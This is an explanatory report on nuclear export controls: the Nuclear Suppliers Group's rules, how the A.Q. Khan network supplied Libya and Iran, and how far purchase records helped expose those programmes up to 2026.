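In 2004 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a catch-all control for goods that are not on its lists. A government should require a licence for an unlisted item that is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". The group's guidelines define that term as work on a nuclear explosive device or its components. They put enrichment plants outside safeguards in a separate category, which the catch-all paragraph does not mention. An official could reasonably argue that a secret enrichment plant is connected with a bomb, but the wording leaves that judgment to each government.

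The catch-all rule works only once somebody suspects a weapons use. Under EU rules, an exporter of unlisted goods needs authorisation if the authorities have warned it that the goods may be used for weapons, and must notify them if it knows of such a use. Member states may also require authorisation when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that Italy, Austria and Sweden have done so, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. Even this stricter rule would probably not have exposed Iraq's copper orders, because the Finnish supplier apparently never became suspicious.

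Members have also agreed that when one of them reports refusing to export a dual-use item, the others will consult that government before approving a sale of it. This rule against undercutting is meant to keep suppliers from gaining sales by being less strict. The group does not decide on licences collectively, so a member may still approve the sale after consulting.

A refusal notice can also affect later sales to the same country. Under the Part 1 text that the IAEA (2012) circulated, suppliers should be especially restrained in transferring sensitive nuclear technology to a state if organisations on its territory are under active refusals from more than one member. Protection is weaker for unlisted goods because the guidelines only encourage members to share information about catch-all refusals.

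A refusal notice links a buyer, an item and a date, and it shows that at least one government found the order worrying. But that government may have acted on a vague tip, and a second refusal prompted by the first notice adds little new evidence.

### Old numbers, slow agreement and outsiders

The composite-tube limit suggests that the parameters go out of date, since it lagged behind the group's own centrifuge figure for about ten years. National law adds a further delay. The US rule of August 2014 put into effect decisions from as far back as 2005. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes a later US rule, of August 2023, that carried out changes from 2019 and 2022. However, the 2010–2013 review produced 54 amendments, and the group has since had a standing body of technical experts to look for obsolete entries. Members also publish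 agreed changes every year and can adopt them without waiting for the IAEA's three-yearly edition. The delay matters less for entries like aluminum, whose threshold depends on a property of the metal, than for electronics, where performance improves quickly.

Every change needs the consent of all 48 governments, so any one of them can block it. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered to the NPT review conference, reports that members agreed on list changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025. That is fair evidence that the group still functions, though the changes it has publicised are mostly technical adjustments that few governments would have reason to oppose. Countries that want to move faster can add their own controls. *New Zealand Explanatory Statement 2025* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025) describes national controls on emerging technology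 that the country adopted alongside like-minded governments. The UK notice of 2025 includes new parameters for a national control on chips suited to AI training. National controls take effect sooner, but a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that has not adopted them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives the example of Russia, which shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 against the declared view of 32 of the 34 members. In 2008 the group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India's safeguarded civilian plants, although India has never joined the NPT and the group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Supporters of the exception can cite what India offered in return, including separating its civilian and military facilities and tightening its export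 controls. The guidelines bind exporters once their government writes them into law, but the government can still approve a sale that other members think it should refuse.

Buyers can also try firms in countries outside the group that make dual-use goods. Some of those countries have complained that members set rules without them and keep nuclear technology from poorer states. The group replies that it has refused exports to few NPT members, and almost all its refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

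The group also has some influence over trade beyond its membership. Before selling listed goods to a country that does not follow the guidelines, a supplier should obtain a promise that the buyer will not re-export them without the supplier's consent. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have export controls against the spread of nuclear weapons, and many non-members use the group's lists for this. A non-member can also declare that it will follow the guidelines, and the group then lists it publicly. Neither the group nor its members check whether the country complies.

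## How were the A.Q. Khan network and Libya's centrifuge programme exposed?

Agents inside A.Q. Khan's network did most to expose it, and trade records mainly helped investigators afterwards. Khan, the scientist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, and his partners had sold Libya an entire centrifuge plant. Firms in several countries made the parts, often without knowing what they were making. US and British intelligence learned in 2000 that Libya was probably the customer, but let the trade run for more than three years before seizing a shipment in October 2003. Libya renounced nuclear weapons that December, and officials have disagreed about how much the seizure influenced that decision.

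### From buyer to seller

Khan studied engineering in Berlin and Delft, where he made contacts he later used, according to an excerpt from Albright's book on the network, published by Simon & Schuster. He then worked for a company helping to build an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. By 1976, two years after India tested a nuclear device, he had taken Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Khan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, but Pakistani industry could not equip it, so he bought parts and machines in Europe, often through engineers he had known for years.

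One of these purchases gave an early warning in 1978, when Pakistani buyers ordered inverters, a kind of frequency changer that can drive centrifuge motors, from the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, asked in the House of Commons whether they were for enriching uranium. They were. Britain restricted such exports later that year, but a first batch had already left, and Pakistan went on buying elsewhere.

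Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how this import business slowly became an export business too. Khan and his associates wanted the profits, and foreign sales gave their European collaborators more work. Khan also resented Western controls on nuclear technology. In the late 1980s he published technical articles that may have doubled as advertising, and in 1987 Iran became his first major customer. In late 1990 he offered centrifuges and a weapon design to Iraq, which was under UN embargo. Because Pakistan was a US ally, Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample. UN inspectors discovered the offer in the mid-1990s, and the Iraqis told them they had received nothing.

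Much of what is public about the network's later years comes from a press release that Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) issued after an investigation of Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir had sold air conditioning to Khan's laboratory in the 1980s and later organised its sales abroad. He described a group of middlemen without a rigid hierarchy. One was Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner's son Urs later worked for Tahir. Tahir had reasons to play down his own part, but investigators elsewhere have confirmed much of his account.

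### What Libya ordered

Libya initially told the IAEA that it had turned to Khan in 1995, but corrected its account after members of the network contradicted it. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* dates the first contact to about a decade earlier.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) gives the revised history. In January 1984 Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who thought it too demanding for Libya's industry. A deal between 1989 and 1991 brought technical information but no complete machines, and the Libyans felt they had overpaid. They went back to Khan in 1995, and in 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more.

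These were P1 machines, the first model Pakistan used in large numbers. The P1 has an aluminum rotor, while its successor, the P2, has one of maraging steel, so it can spin faster and enrich more uranium. (The IAEA calls the Libyan versions L-1 and L-2.) Two sample P2s reached Libya in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems needed to run them.

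Albright and Hinderstein count roughly a hundred different components in each P2, so the order came to about a million parts. They estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million. Salisbury recounts for RUSI that when American officials mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

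Iraq handled its own procurement for its enrichment programme in the 1980s. Libya had too little industry and expertise to do the same, so it left most of the procurement to the Khan network. An analyst watching for Libyan orders would have seen only a small part of the trade, because the firms making the parts dealt with middlemen in Dubai. The network chose each workshop for the parts it could make, and the IAEA eventually traced the supply chain to 13 countries.

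| Where | Work for Libya | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Sample centrifuges, P1 machines and parts, designs | Reached Libya |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminum parts, about 15 per cent of all components | Four consignments to Dubai; officials seized the last on its way to Libya |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies, ring magnets | At least some reached Libya |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and a furnace for a Libyan workshop | Reached Libya through Dubai |
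| South Africa | Equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it off | Never left the factory |

The Libyan workshop, code-named 1001, was supposed to make spare parts and additional centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that it might also have had to make whatever the network failed to deliver, possibly including the rotors, which are the hardest part of the machine to make.

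### A factory with an oil-industry customer

In 2001 Tahir considered making parts in Turkey, then took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a Malaysian petroleum services group. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff at its factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, and machined parts for vehicles and other equipment. Tahir told the firm he wanted components for the oil and gas industry. The order was worth an estimated 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time.

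Urs Tinner joined the factory as a technical consultant in April 2002. He set up machine tools obtained partly through his father and his brother Marco's company. The staff told police that he erased drawings from the company's computers, and that he took back each drawing once they had finished the part, saying he was guarding trade secrets. They found this explanation plausible enough.

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum bars and tubes from a German metal company's subsidiary in Singapore. The two alloys, 6061 and 6082, required no licence. Even when hardened, 6061 falls well short of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's strength threshold for aluminum. The finished parts did fall under the group's trigger list, which covers equipment especially designed for enrichment. But Malaysia did not belong to the group, and its atomic energy law did not cover such parts.

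The parts were also hard to recognise. After the seizure, police showed photographs of them to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The specialists could not confirm that the parts were for a centrifuge and said they would need to see much more of the assembly. However, the Inspector General of Police had an interest in defending a Malaysian company, and engineers handling the parts could have learned more than photographs showed. Albright and Hinderstein accept the police conclusion that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities, but their account relies on the same investigation.

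Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai. Its records did not trace the goods beyond Dubai, and police found no document showing a delivery to Libya. A customs officer in Malaysia would have seen only aluminum parts bound for a commercial hub.

### The BBC China

British intelligence had known since at least March 2002 that Khan had production facilities in Malaysia, and it followed the parts along the supply chain. In Dubai, Tahir arranged to ship five containers of parts to Libya on the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter. The manifest listed the contents as used machine parts, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal.

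The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that an American spy satellite was tracking the ship as it left the Suez Canal. US and British officials alerted the German government, which helped them reach the owner in Hamburg. The company cooperated, and a US Navy ship escorted the freighter to Taranto in southern Italy, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). Tobey says the freighter arrived on 3 October 2003, while the Malaysian police and Salisbury say 4 October.

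At Taranto the officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. American military trucks then took the containers to a guarded warehouse. They held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police list nine kinds of part, about 25,000 pieces in all. There were 2,208 each of the casings, the molecular pumps and the crash rings, so the batch, which contained no rotors, was probably for about 2,200 centrifuges.

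The officials missed other cargo. Tahir told police that the ship was also carrying equipment from a Turkish supplier for Libya's workshop, and that nobody stopped the equipment. Two weeks later, he said, he sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier through Dubai. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), published that May, says that a container of P2 parts also escaped the search of the *BBC China*. The container arrived in Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had renounced its weapons programme, and Libya reported it to the agency. It is unclear why it took five months to arrive. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) says that these parts, too, came from Malaysia.

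American officials later disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries had agreed in 2003 to help one another stop weapons shipments, deserved credit for the seizure. Condoleezza Rice cited the seizure as a success for the initiative, but George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway, but that it was easier because Germany and Italy had joined. Either way, it depended on intelligence to identify the ship.

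### What Libya handed over

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page outline of more than 20 years of nuclear work, much of it secret. American and British teams then removed the equipment. Tobey lists two tons of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), 38 tons of maraging steel, parts for thousands of centrifuges, and machines for forming tubes.

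The programme was much less advanced than its purchases suggested. IAEA inspectors found the P2 parts in unopened boxes, and the only P2 rotating parts Libya had received were those in its two samples. Libya had begun to link P1 machines together but had completed none of the planned groups by April 2002, when it decided to move the equipment for security reasons. It told inspectors that it had never put uranium into the machines.

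Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein trace the documents to a Chinese warhead design that Pakistan had received in the early 1980s. The network delivered them to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, and Libya said it had not assessed whether they were credible. The IAEA called this surprising, given the effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but found no sign of work on a weapon.

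US agencies had been mostly right about what Libya had bought but had overestimated what it could do with it. A 1999 estimate put the earliest date for a Libyan weapon at 2015. In 2001, as reports of new purchases came in, analysts moved the date to 2007, assuming Libya would have foreign help. The Libya chapter of the US commission's *Case Study* attributes the error partly to the volume of reporting on purchases. Analysts knew a lot about what Libya was acquiring but little about whether its engineers could assemble it, and they often treated the purchases as a measure of capability. Still, Albright and Hinderstein think Libya might have had a working plant in four or five years if the network had kept helping.

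### The equipment in South Africa

Some of Libya's order was still in a factory outside Johannesburg when the programme ended. According to the Los Angeles Times, that part of the order began with a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman based in South Africa, a $1 million commission to find a manufacturer for some pipework, which he said was for a refinery. Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, an engineer who had worked on South Africa's own enrichment programme in the 1980s.

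Over the next three years Meyer's company, Tradefin, built a two-storey steel system of pipes, pumps and valves. It stood on the factory floor in plain view of visitors. In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing it, and workers then packed it into 11 containers. Meyer was still waiting for a delivery address when Libya renounced its programme. He later admitted he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer did not know whose. Wisser said he had thought it was for purifying water, which a magistrate found unconvincing.

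Trade records did help here. Tradefin had imported a specialised lathe from a Dubai company in late 2000, failed to get the steel it needed for rotors, and sent the lathe back a year later. American investigators found the same machine in Libya, along with import and export documents. In December 2003 they asked South Africa to look into Tradefin, but the police found only the paperwork for the lathe. Libya had told the IAEA that its engineers had studied a full set of supporting equipment in another African country. In August 2004 the IAEA reported that it was looking for a consignment of such equipment that had never reached Libya. South African police raided Tradefin's factory on 1 September and found the containers, with five trunks of designs and other documents.

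Libya said the equipment was to support all 10,000 centrifuges, but the Los Angeles Times describes a system for 1,000. The head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office put the equipment's value at about $33 million. No intelligence service is known to have spotted it while Tradefin was building it.

### Was it the purchases or the agents?

American and British officials credit agents above all. According to the *Case Study*, US analysts agreed that penetrating the network was critical to their understanding of Libya's nuclear work. Tenet said that spies had got inside it through several years of daring operations. Tobey recounts that in September 2003 Tenet showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, blueprints that the CIA had stolen from Khan. Jim Lawler, a former CIA officer, says in Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3* that he led the team that penetrated the network.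 In a 2009 Swiss television documentary, Urs Tinner said that he had tipped off US intelligence about the shipment to Libya. If so, Tinner, the consultant who kept information from SCOPE's staff, was at some point helping the CIA.

Sources like these could report directly what the parts were for and who had ordered them, whereas analysts watching trade would have had to infer both from aluminum parts shipped to Dubai under a false description. The public accounts do not credit customs statistics, licence applications or refused orders with the discovery, but they leave out most of the methods, so trade data may have contributed in ways that are still secret.

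The agencies tracked goods and money, but they started from people. British intelligence identified the network's main members, then investigated their businesses, and eventually learned the names of their banks and shipping companies. By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had an incomplete picture of enrichment equipment going to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya. By September it knew that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In July 2002 the committee concluded that Khan's network was central to the whole Libyan programme.

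Documents became more useful once investigators knew whom to ask. SCOPE's delivery notes let police reconstruct the four consignments, and the IAEA checked Libya's story against shipping and payment records. The seized parts were also valuable evidence because, as Salisbury points out, the United States and Britain could show them to others without revealing all of their sources inside the network.

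### Did the seizure change Libya's mind?

Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, as the Iraq war was beginning and more than six months before the *BBC China* reached Taranto. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and intelligence chief Musa Kusa told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons programmes. CIA and British officers met the Libyans in April, May and August but could not get them to accept verification. In early September Gaddafi told the CIA's Steve Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file". He was angry at the idea of inspections but said visits by experts might be acceptable.

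On 7 October, days after the seizure, a British officer confronted the Libyans about the ship's cargo. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They then agreed to let American and British experts in, and the first visit started on 19 October. Libya still held back information until the two governments presented more evidence in late November. In December it acknowledged the nuclear weapons programme and the weapon design.

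The commission called the seizure a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programmes. But IAEA officials told the Guardian, in a report carried by the Mail & Guardian, that they believed Gaddafi himself had told the Americans about the shipment to show good faith. Tobey's account makes this hard to accept, since in it the British officer told the Libyans about the seizure and Libya had to explain the cargo away. The IAEA officials were also poorly placed to know, because Libya did not brief their director general until the day after its announcement. The American officials who credited the seizure had an interest in doing so, though, since it was their own success.

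Libya had other reasons to settle. It had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, mainly to attract investment, and the invasion of Iraq probably added to the pressure. The commission also suggests that slow progress on the weapon may have made the programme easier to give up. The seizure therefore cannot explain why Libya started talking. It explains much better why Libya agreed to a visit within two weeks, after refusing verification for half a year. Gaddafi could no longer expect to negotiate while secretly receiving centrifuge parts.

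### Why it took so long

The United States and its allies had hints for more than a decade. Western intelligence suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, and a few years later inspectors learned of the offer to Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein blame successive Pakistani governments for denying everything and blocking investigations, and Washington for often putting other priorities first. Until 1999, US analysts also regarded Libya as too inept to build a nuclear weapon, so it seemed an unlikely customer.

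Export controls did little to help expose the network. It faced few legal obstacles in countries such as Malaysia, and it benefited from Turkey's and South Africa's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because companies there could buy from other member states with hardly any checks on how they would use the goods. Each workshop also saw only its own share of the work, and many suppliers did not know what it was for.

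Once the agencies understood the network, they deliberately waited to act. Tenet wrote that acting on the first piece of evidence may cut off only part of a network and let the rest grow back. British officials also waited, to learn more about Khan's other customers, but by early 2003 they were worried about Libya's progress and decided that waiting had become too dangerous. Collins and Frantz argue in *Fallout* that the action came much too late.

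Waiting gave Libya time to acquire more. Most of its uranium hexafluoride arrived in February 2001 and the weapon design about a year later, both after American and British intelligence had linked Khan's shipments to Libya. Waiting also let the agencies learn enough to pick out five containers on one ship and to confront both Gaddafi and Musharraf with detailed evidence. Even so, after years of watching, they had apparently missed the 200 tons of equipment on Meyer's factory floor. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and was pardoned, and the IAEA was not allowed to question him in person.

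## What did purchases show about Iran's nuclear programme?

Iran began buying centrifuge technology from A.Q. Khan's network in 1987. Western governments noticed many of Iran's later orders and blocked some. But nothing on the public record suggests that the orders led anyone to the enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group revealed in August 2002. Purchase records were more useful after that, when the IAEA could compare them with Iran's account of its programme. The agency has lost much of that ability since June 2025, because Iran has kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

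### What Iran bought from Khan's network

Before its 1979 revolution, Iran signed contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers for nuclear power and fuel services, but they came to nothing. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iranian officials told inspectors that they decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market. In February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter within a week.

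Iran says that only one handwritten page survives from the network's 1987 offer. According to Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005), the IAEA's deputy head, Pierre Goldschmidt, told its board that the page seemed to be an offer of a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings for making more. The IAEA papers forwarded with Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) also mention materials for 2,000 machines. Iran maintains that it received only drawings and some parts of two centrifuges.

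*Concentric Circles* (Stein 2014) adds that Khan's representative in Dubai gave the Iranians a list of European companies that made the dual-use equipment they would need. The list mattered because Iran wanted to build its centrifuges itself, whereas Libya later ordered a finished plant. Iran's own buyers had to approach suppliers, so the suppliers and their governments had a chance to notice what Iran was seeking.

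The network also gave Iran 15 pages of instructions for turning uranium gas into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a weapon part. Iran said it had not asked for the instructions, and by 2007 the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had tried the casting.

A second deal followed in 1993. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods Iran received under it between 1994 and 1996. An analyst who had learned of the Libyan order at the time would have identified the goods correctly but expected them to go to Libya. The parts were of poor quality, and in 1996 the network compensated Iran with drawings of the more advanced P-2 centrifuge.

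Iran had only three researchers working on the P-1 centrifuge until 1993 and still struggled to make reliable machines for years afterwards. Its purchases increased at the end of the 1990s, once the machines worked and officials were choosing a site for a plant. Iran then imported vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminum.

### What outsiders knew before August 2002

Iran's buyers drew attention long before they ordered in bulk. Stein cites reports by Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered the nuclear trade. In December 1993 Hibbs wrote that the United States was suspicious of what Sharif University of Technology in Tehran was trying to buy in Europe. A senior German official told him that Germany would block any export that listed the university as its destination. Three months later Hibbs reported that German intelligence thought a Physics Research Centre at the university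 was buying nuclear-related materials for the military.

An article by Andrew Koch and Jeanette Wolf in the *Nonproliferation Review* brought the centre's name to the wider public in autumn 1997, according to Israel Defense's *Unmasking Iran's "Research Institute"*. In February 1998 Britain identified the centre as a buyer for nuclear weapons work but noted that it also did ordinary business, in a notice quoted in Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*. Around 2000 the CIA told Congress in unclassified reports that Iran was seeking nuclear equipment abroad, especially in Russia.

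These governments therefore had a suspected buyer and a fair idea of what it wanted. As far as published accounts show, they did not know where the equipment would end up, since an order addressed to a university in Tehran does not reveal a construction site some 200 km to the south.

The publicity also made the buyer harder to follow. Albright and Brannan found in *The Physics Research Center Telexes* that the centre used Sharif University's name less often after the 1993 press reports. An official still watching for that name would have seen orders decline and might have thought the problem was going away.

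The National Council of Resistance of Iran revealed Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak on 14 August 2002, crediting sources inside Iran. ISIS, Albright's research group, published commercial satellite images of the sites that December. Jeffrey Lewis, who founded the blog Arms Control Wonk, has argued that US intelligence was already watching Natanz before the announcement. If so, the agencies may have found it through imagery or agents, or perhaps through purchases they have never disclosed, but the public evidence best supports informants as the source of the discovery.

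The IAEA started from published reports that linked a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran to enrichment. In February 2003 its officials asked Iran about the workshop. Iranian officials admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using nuclear material, according to the IAEA (2003). Iran later acknowledged that it had put uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999.

### The centre behind the university

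Albright and Brannan studied about 1,600 telexes (typed messages that companies exchanged before email) related to the Physics Research Centre's foreign purchases in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Iran set up the centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in north Tehran and said its job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents. Its head, Abbas Shahmoradi, had taught at Sharif University and worked for an Iranian missile manufacturer.

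Stein lists some of the goods that the centre tried to import:

| Item | Use in an enrichment programme | Ordinary use at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum equipment | Removing air from centrifuges and pipes | Physics laboratories, coating mirrors |
| Magnets | Centrifuge bearings | Teaching experiments |
| Balancing machine | Checking that rotors spin evenly | Mechanical engineering |
| 45 cylinders of fluorine, 2.2 kg each | Making uranium hexafluoride | Chemical research |
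| Mass spectrometer for uranium hexafluoride | Measuring how far the gas is enriched | Research on uranium isotopes |

A well-equipped university could want any of the first three items. The mass spectrometer is harder to explain because few physics departments handle uranium hexafluoride. Nearly 100 kg of fluorine is also a lot for a teaching laboratory. Stein still accepts that Shahmoradi could have been buying for the university's physics department.

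The telexes also give evidence of who was paying. The university's purchasing department sent the orders, but when payment fell due, the centre and Shahmoradi appeared as the responsible party. After an Iranian bank's Frankfurt branch did not pay one European supplier, the branch sent its questions to the centre's telex number. Another order carried a number that Albright and Brannan associate with the centre's centrifuge department, although the messages mentioned only the university. The supplier declined to quote because it understood the request to be for "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment".

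According to Albright and Brannan's *Telexes*, the centre also used the name of Kala Naft, an oil-industry purchasing company, to order ceramic balls. The company apparently knew nothing about the order. The centre probably used a second university to order an American minicomputer.

Most of these messages mean little on their own. A bank's query about a late payment is routine, and an order number is useful only to an analyst who has seen the same format elsewhere. A few hundred of them together can show that one office was buying under several names, and that its orders covered centrifuges, uranium conversion and heavy water. But because the telexes all come from one buyer's correspondence, having many of them makes the buyer's identity much clearer and its purpose less so.

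The journalist Gareth Porter disputes this whole reading in Truthout's *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme*. He argues that analysts saw sensitive goods and a military-linked telex number and wrongly assumed that the military was the customer. Iran told the IAEA that the university had wanted the goods for itself, including magnets for student experiments and fluorine for research on plastic containers. Since Shahmoradi had worked at the university, a professor helping colleagues with imports would have left some of the same traces in the telexes.

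Two pieces of evidence weaken that explanation but don't disprove it. In 1991 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the university and later Iran's foreign minister, signed a letter assuring a supplier that its goods were for teaching or student research, yet Shahmoradi handled the purchase. Israel Hayom reported that Iran's UN mission denied Salehi had done anything illicit. Then in 2004, investigators traced American equipment sold to the university to the centre's headquarters. The telexes about this equipment concern whole body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person. Iran had misled the supplier about the end user, but the equipment suits a centre that prepares for nuclear accidents.

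### How the IAEA judged Iran's answers

From 2003 inspectors, unlike foreign agencies, could ask Iran about its purchases and compare the answers with other records. They interviewed Iranian officials and members of Khan's network, and collected information on orders from elsewhere. Iran's account of the steel and aluminum it imported for the P-1 centrifuge matched the IAEA's own information on dates and quantities.

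The P-2 centrifuge was a harder case. Iran received the drawings in 1996 but said it did no work on them until 2002, a gap that invited suspicion. The IAEA looked for signs that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in those years and found no credible evidence that it had. An earlier report of such a purchase did not hold up. The absence of known purchases is weak evidence that Iran did no work on the P-2, but it was consistent with Iranian officials' statements to inspectors that they lacked the technical skill at the time.

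In 2002 Iran hired a private company to make a modified P-2 centrifuge. Its owner bought 150 suitable magnets and then tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. An order that size makes little sense for a small research contract. It suggests that somebody was already thinking about an enrichment plant, though the owner might have been hoping for business that never came.

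The IAEA concluded that Iran's statements about the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges were consistent with its findings, but said in 2007 that it could not draw conclusions about the original purpose of parts of the programme. By February 2008 it no longer considered the uranium particles on university equipment an open question, but it still wanted answers about purchases by military-linked institutes.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) took a firmer view, concluding that military-related people and organisations had tried, sometimes successfully, to buy nuclear-related and dual-use goods. By then the agency held more than a thousand pages of documents from one member state, which seemed to describe weapons research, and information from more than ten other states. Iran had responded to the documents in 2008 with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names and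 organisations but called the evidence forged. The new information covered purchases, travel, financial records and safety arrangements, and the IAEA found that it was consistent in technical content, people and dates. The agency judged the information as a whole to be "overall, credible".

This evidence was stronger than the telexes alone, because a forger would have had to match records held by several governments. But some of those governments may have relied on the same original source, and outsiders cannot check how many did.

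In its final assessment of December 2015, excerpted in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the IAEA concluded that Iran's weapons-related work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. Iran built a large enrichment programme through many years of buying nuclear goods, but it made much less progress towards a weapon than one might infer from a list of its suspicious orders.

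### One order for 100,000 magnets

A single order is much harder to interpret, as a dispute in 2013 shows. *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears* (Warrick, 2013) reported that Iran had tried to buy 100,000 ring-shaped magnets from China in 2011. Their dimensions appeared to match those of the magnets in the IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1. ISIS, which had obtained the purchase orders, concluded that Iran intended to greatly expand its centrifuge programme.

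At two magnets per machine, the order was enough for 50,000 centrifuges. In November 2011 Iran had about 8,000 installed in the main plant at Natanz. It had given the IAEA a detailed design for only one hall, which would hold around 24,000. The order therefore suggested either that Iran had very large plans or that someone had misjudged the magnets' purpose. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Latest Smoking Gun on Iran's Nuclear Program Just Another Misfire* cites objections by the physicist Yousaf Butt, including that magnets of this general kind are common in loudspeakers.

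Nobody established whether the magnets arrived. But inspectors were counting centrifuges at Natanz, and in the following years they never found close to 50,000. That does not prove the order was innocent, since the sale may have failed, but the counts meant that governments did not have to guess Iran's capacity from a purchase order.

### Sanctions and a legal way to buy

The magnets were illegal to sell to Iran whatever their purpose. In December 2006 UN Security Council resolution 1737 had required all states to prevent the supply of goods that could contribute to Iran's enrichment work (IAEA, 2007). It also required states to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, including Kalaye Electric. An official who received an order from a listed buyer could refuse it without working out the end use.

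In June 2010 the Security Council added a panel of up to eight experts to investigate violations. Its members examined seized cargoes and compared cases from different countries, so they could spot a front company that appeared in several cases. They depended on governments to report seizures, and a government embarrassed by its own exporters had little reason to report them.

In the 2015 nuclear agreement with six major powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. When the agreement took effect in January 2016, the panel ended and a procurement channel replaced the general ban. A government whose company wanted to sell Iran goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists had to ask the Security Council for approval, and a working group of the agreement's parties reviewed each proposal. Iran had to let the IAEA check where it used trigger-list items and let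 the exporting state check where it used dual-use items.

The channel made undeclared purchases easier to judge. Buying a listed vacuum pump outside the channel violated the agreement, whatever the buyer wanted it for. But governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first three years. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, which made foreign companies even less willing to trade with Iran.

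In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments and started the process for restoring UN sanctions. The old resolutions came back into force on 27 September. Russia and China consider the restoration invalid, and a new panel would have trouble getting information from governments that deny it has any legal basis.

### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began its bombing campaign that morning. The United States joined the campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants within 12 days. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report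 says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the campaign's targets.

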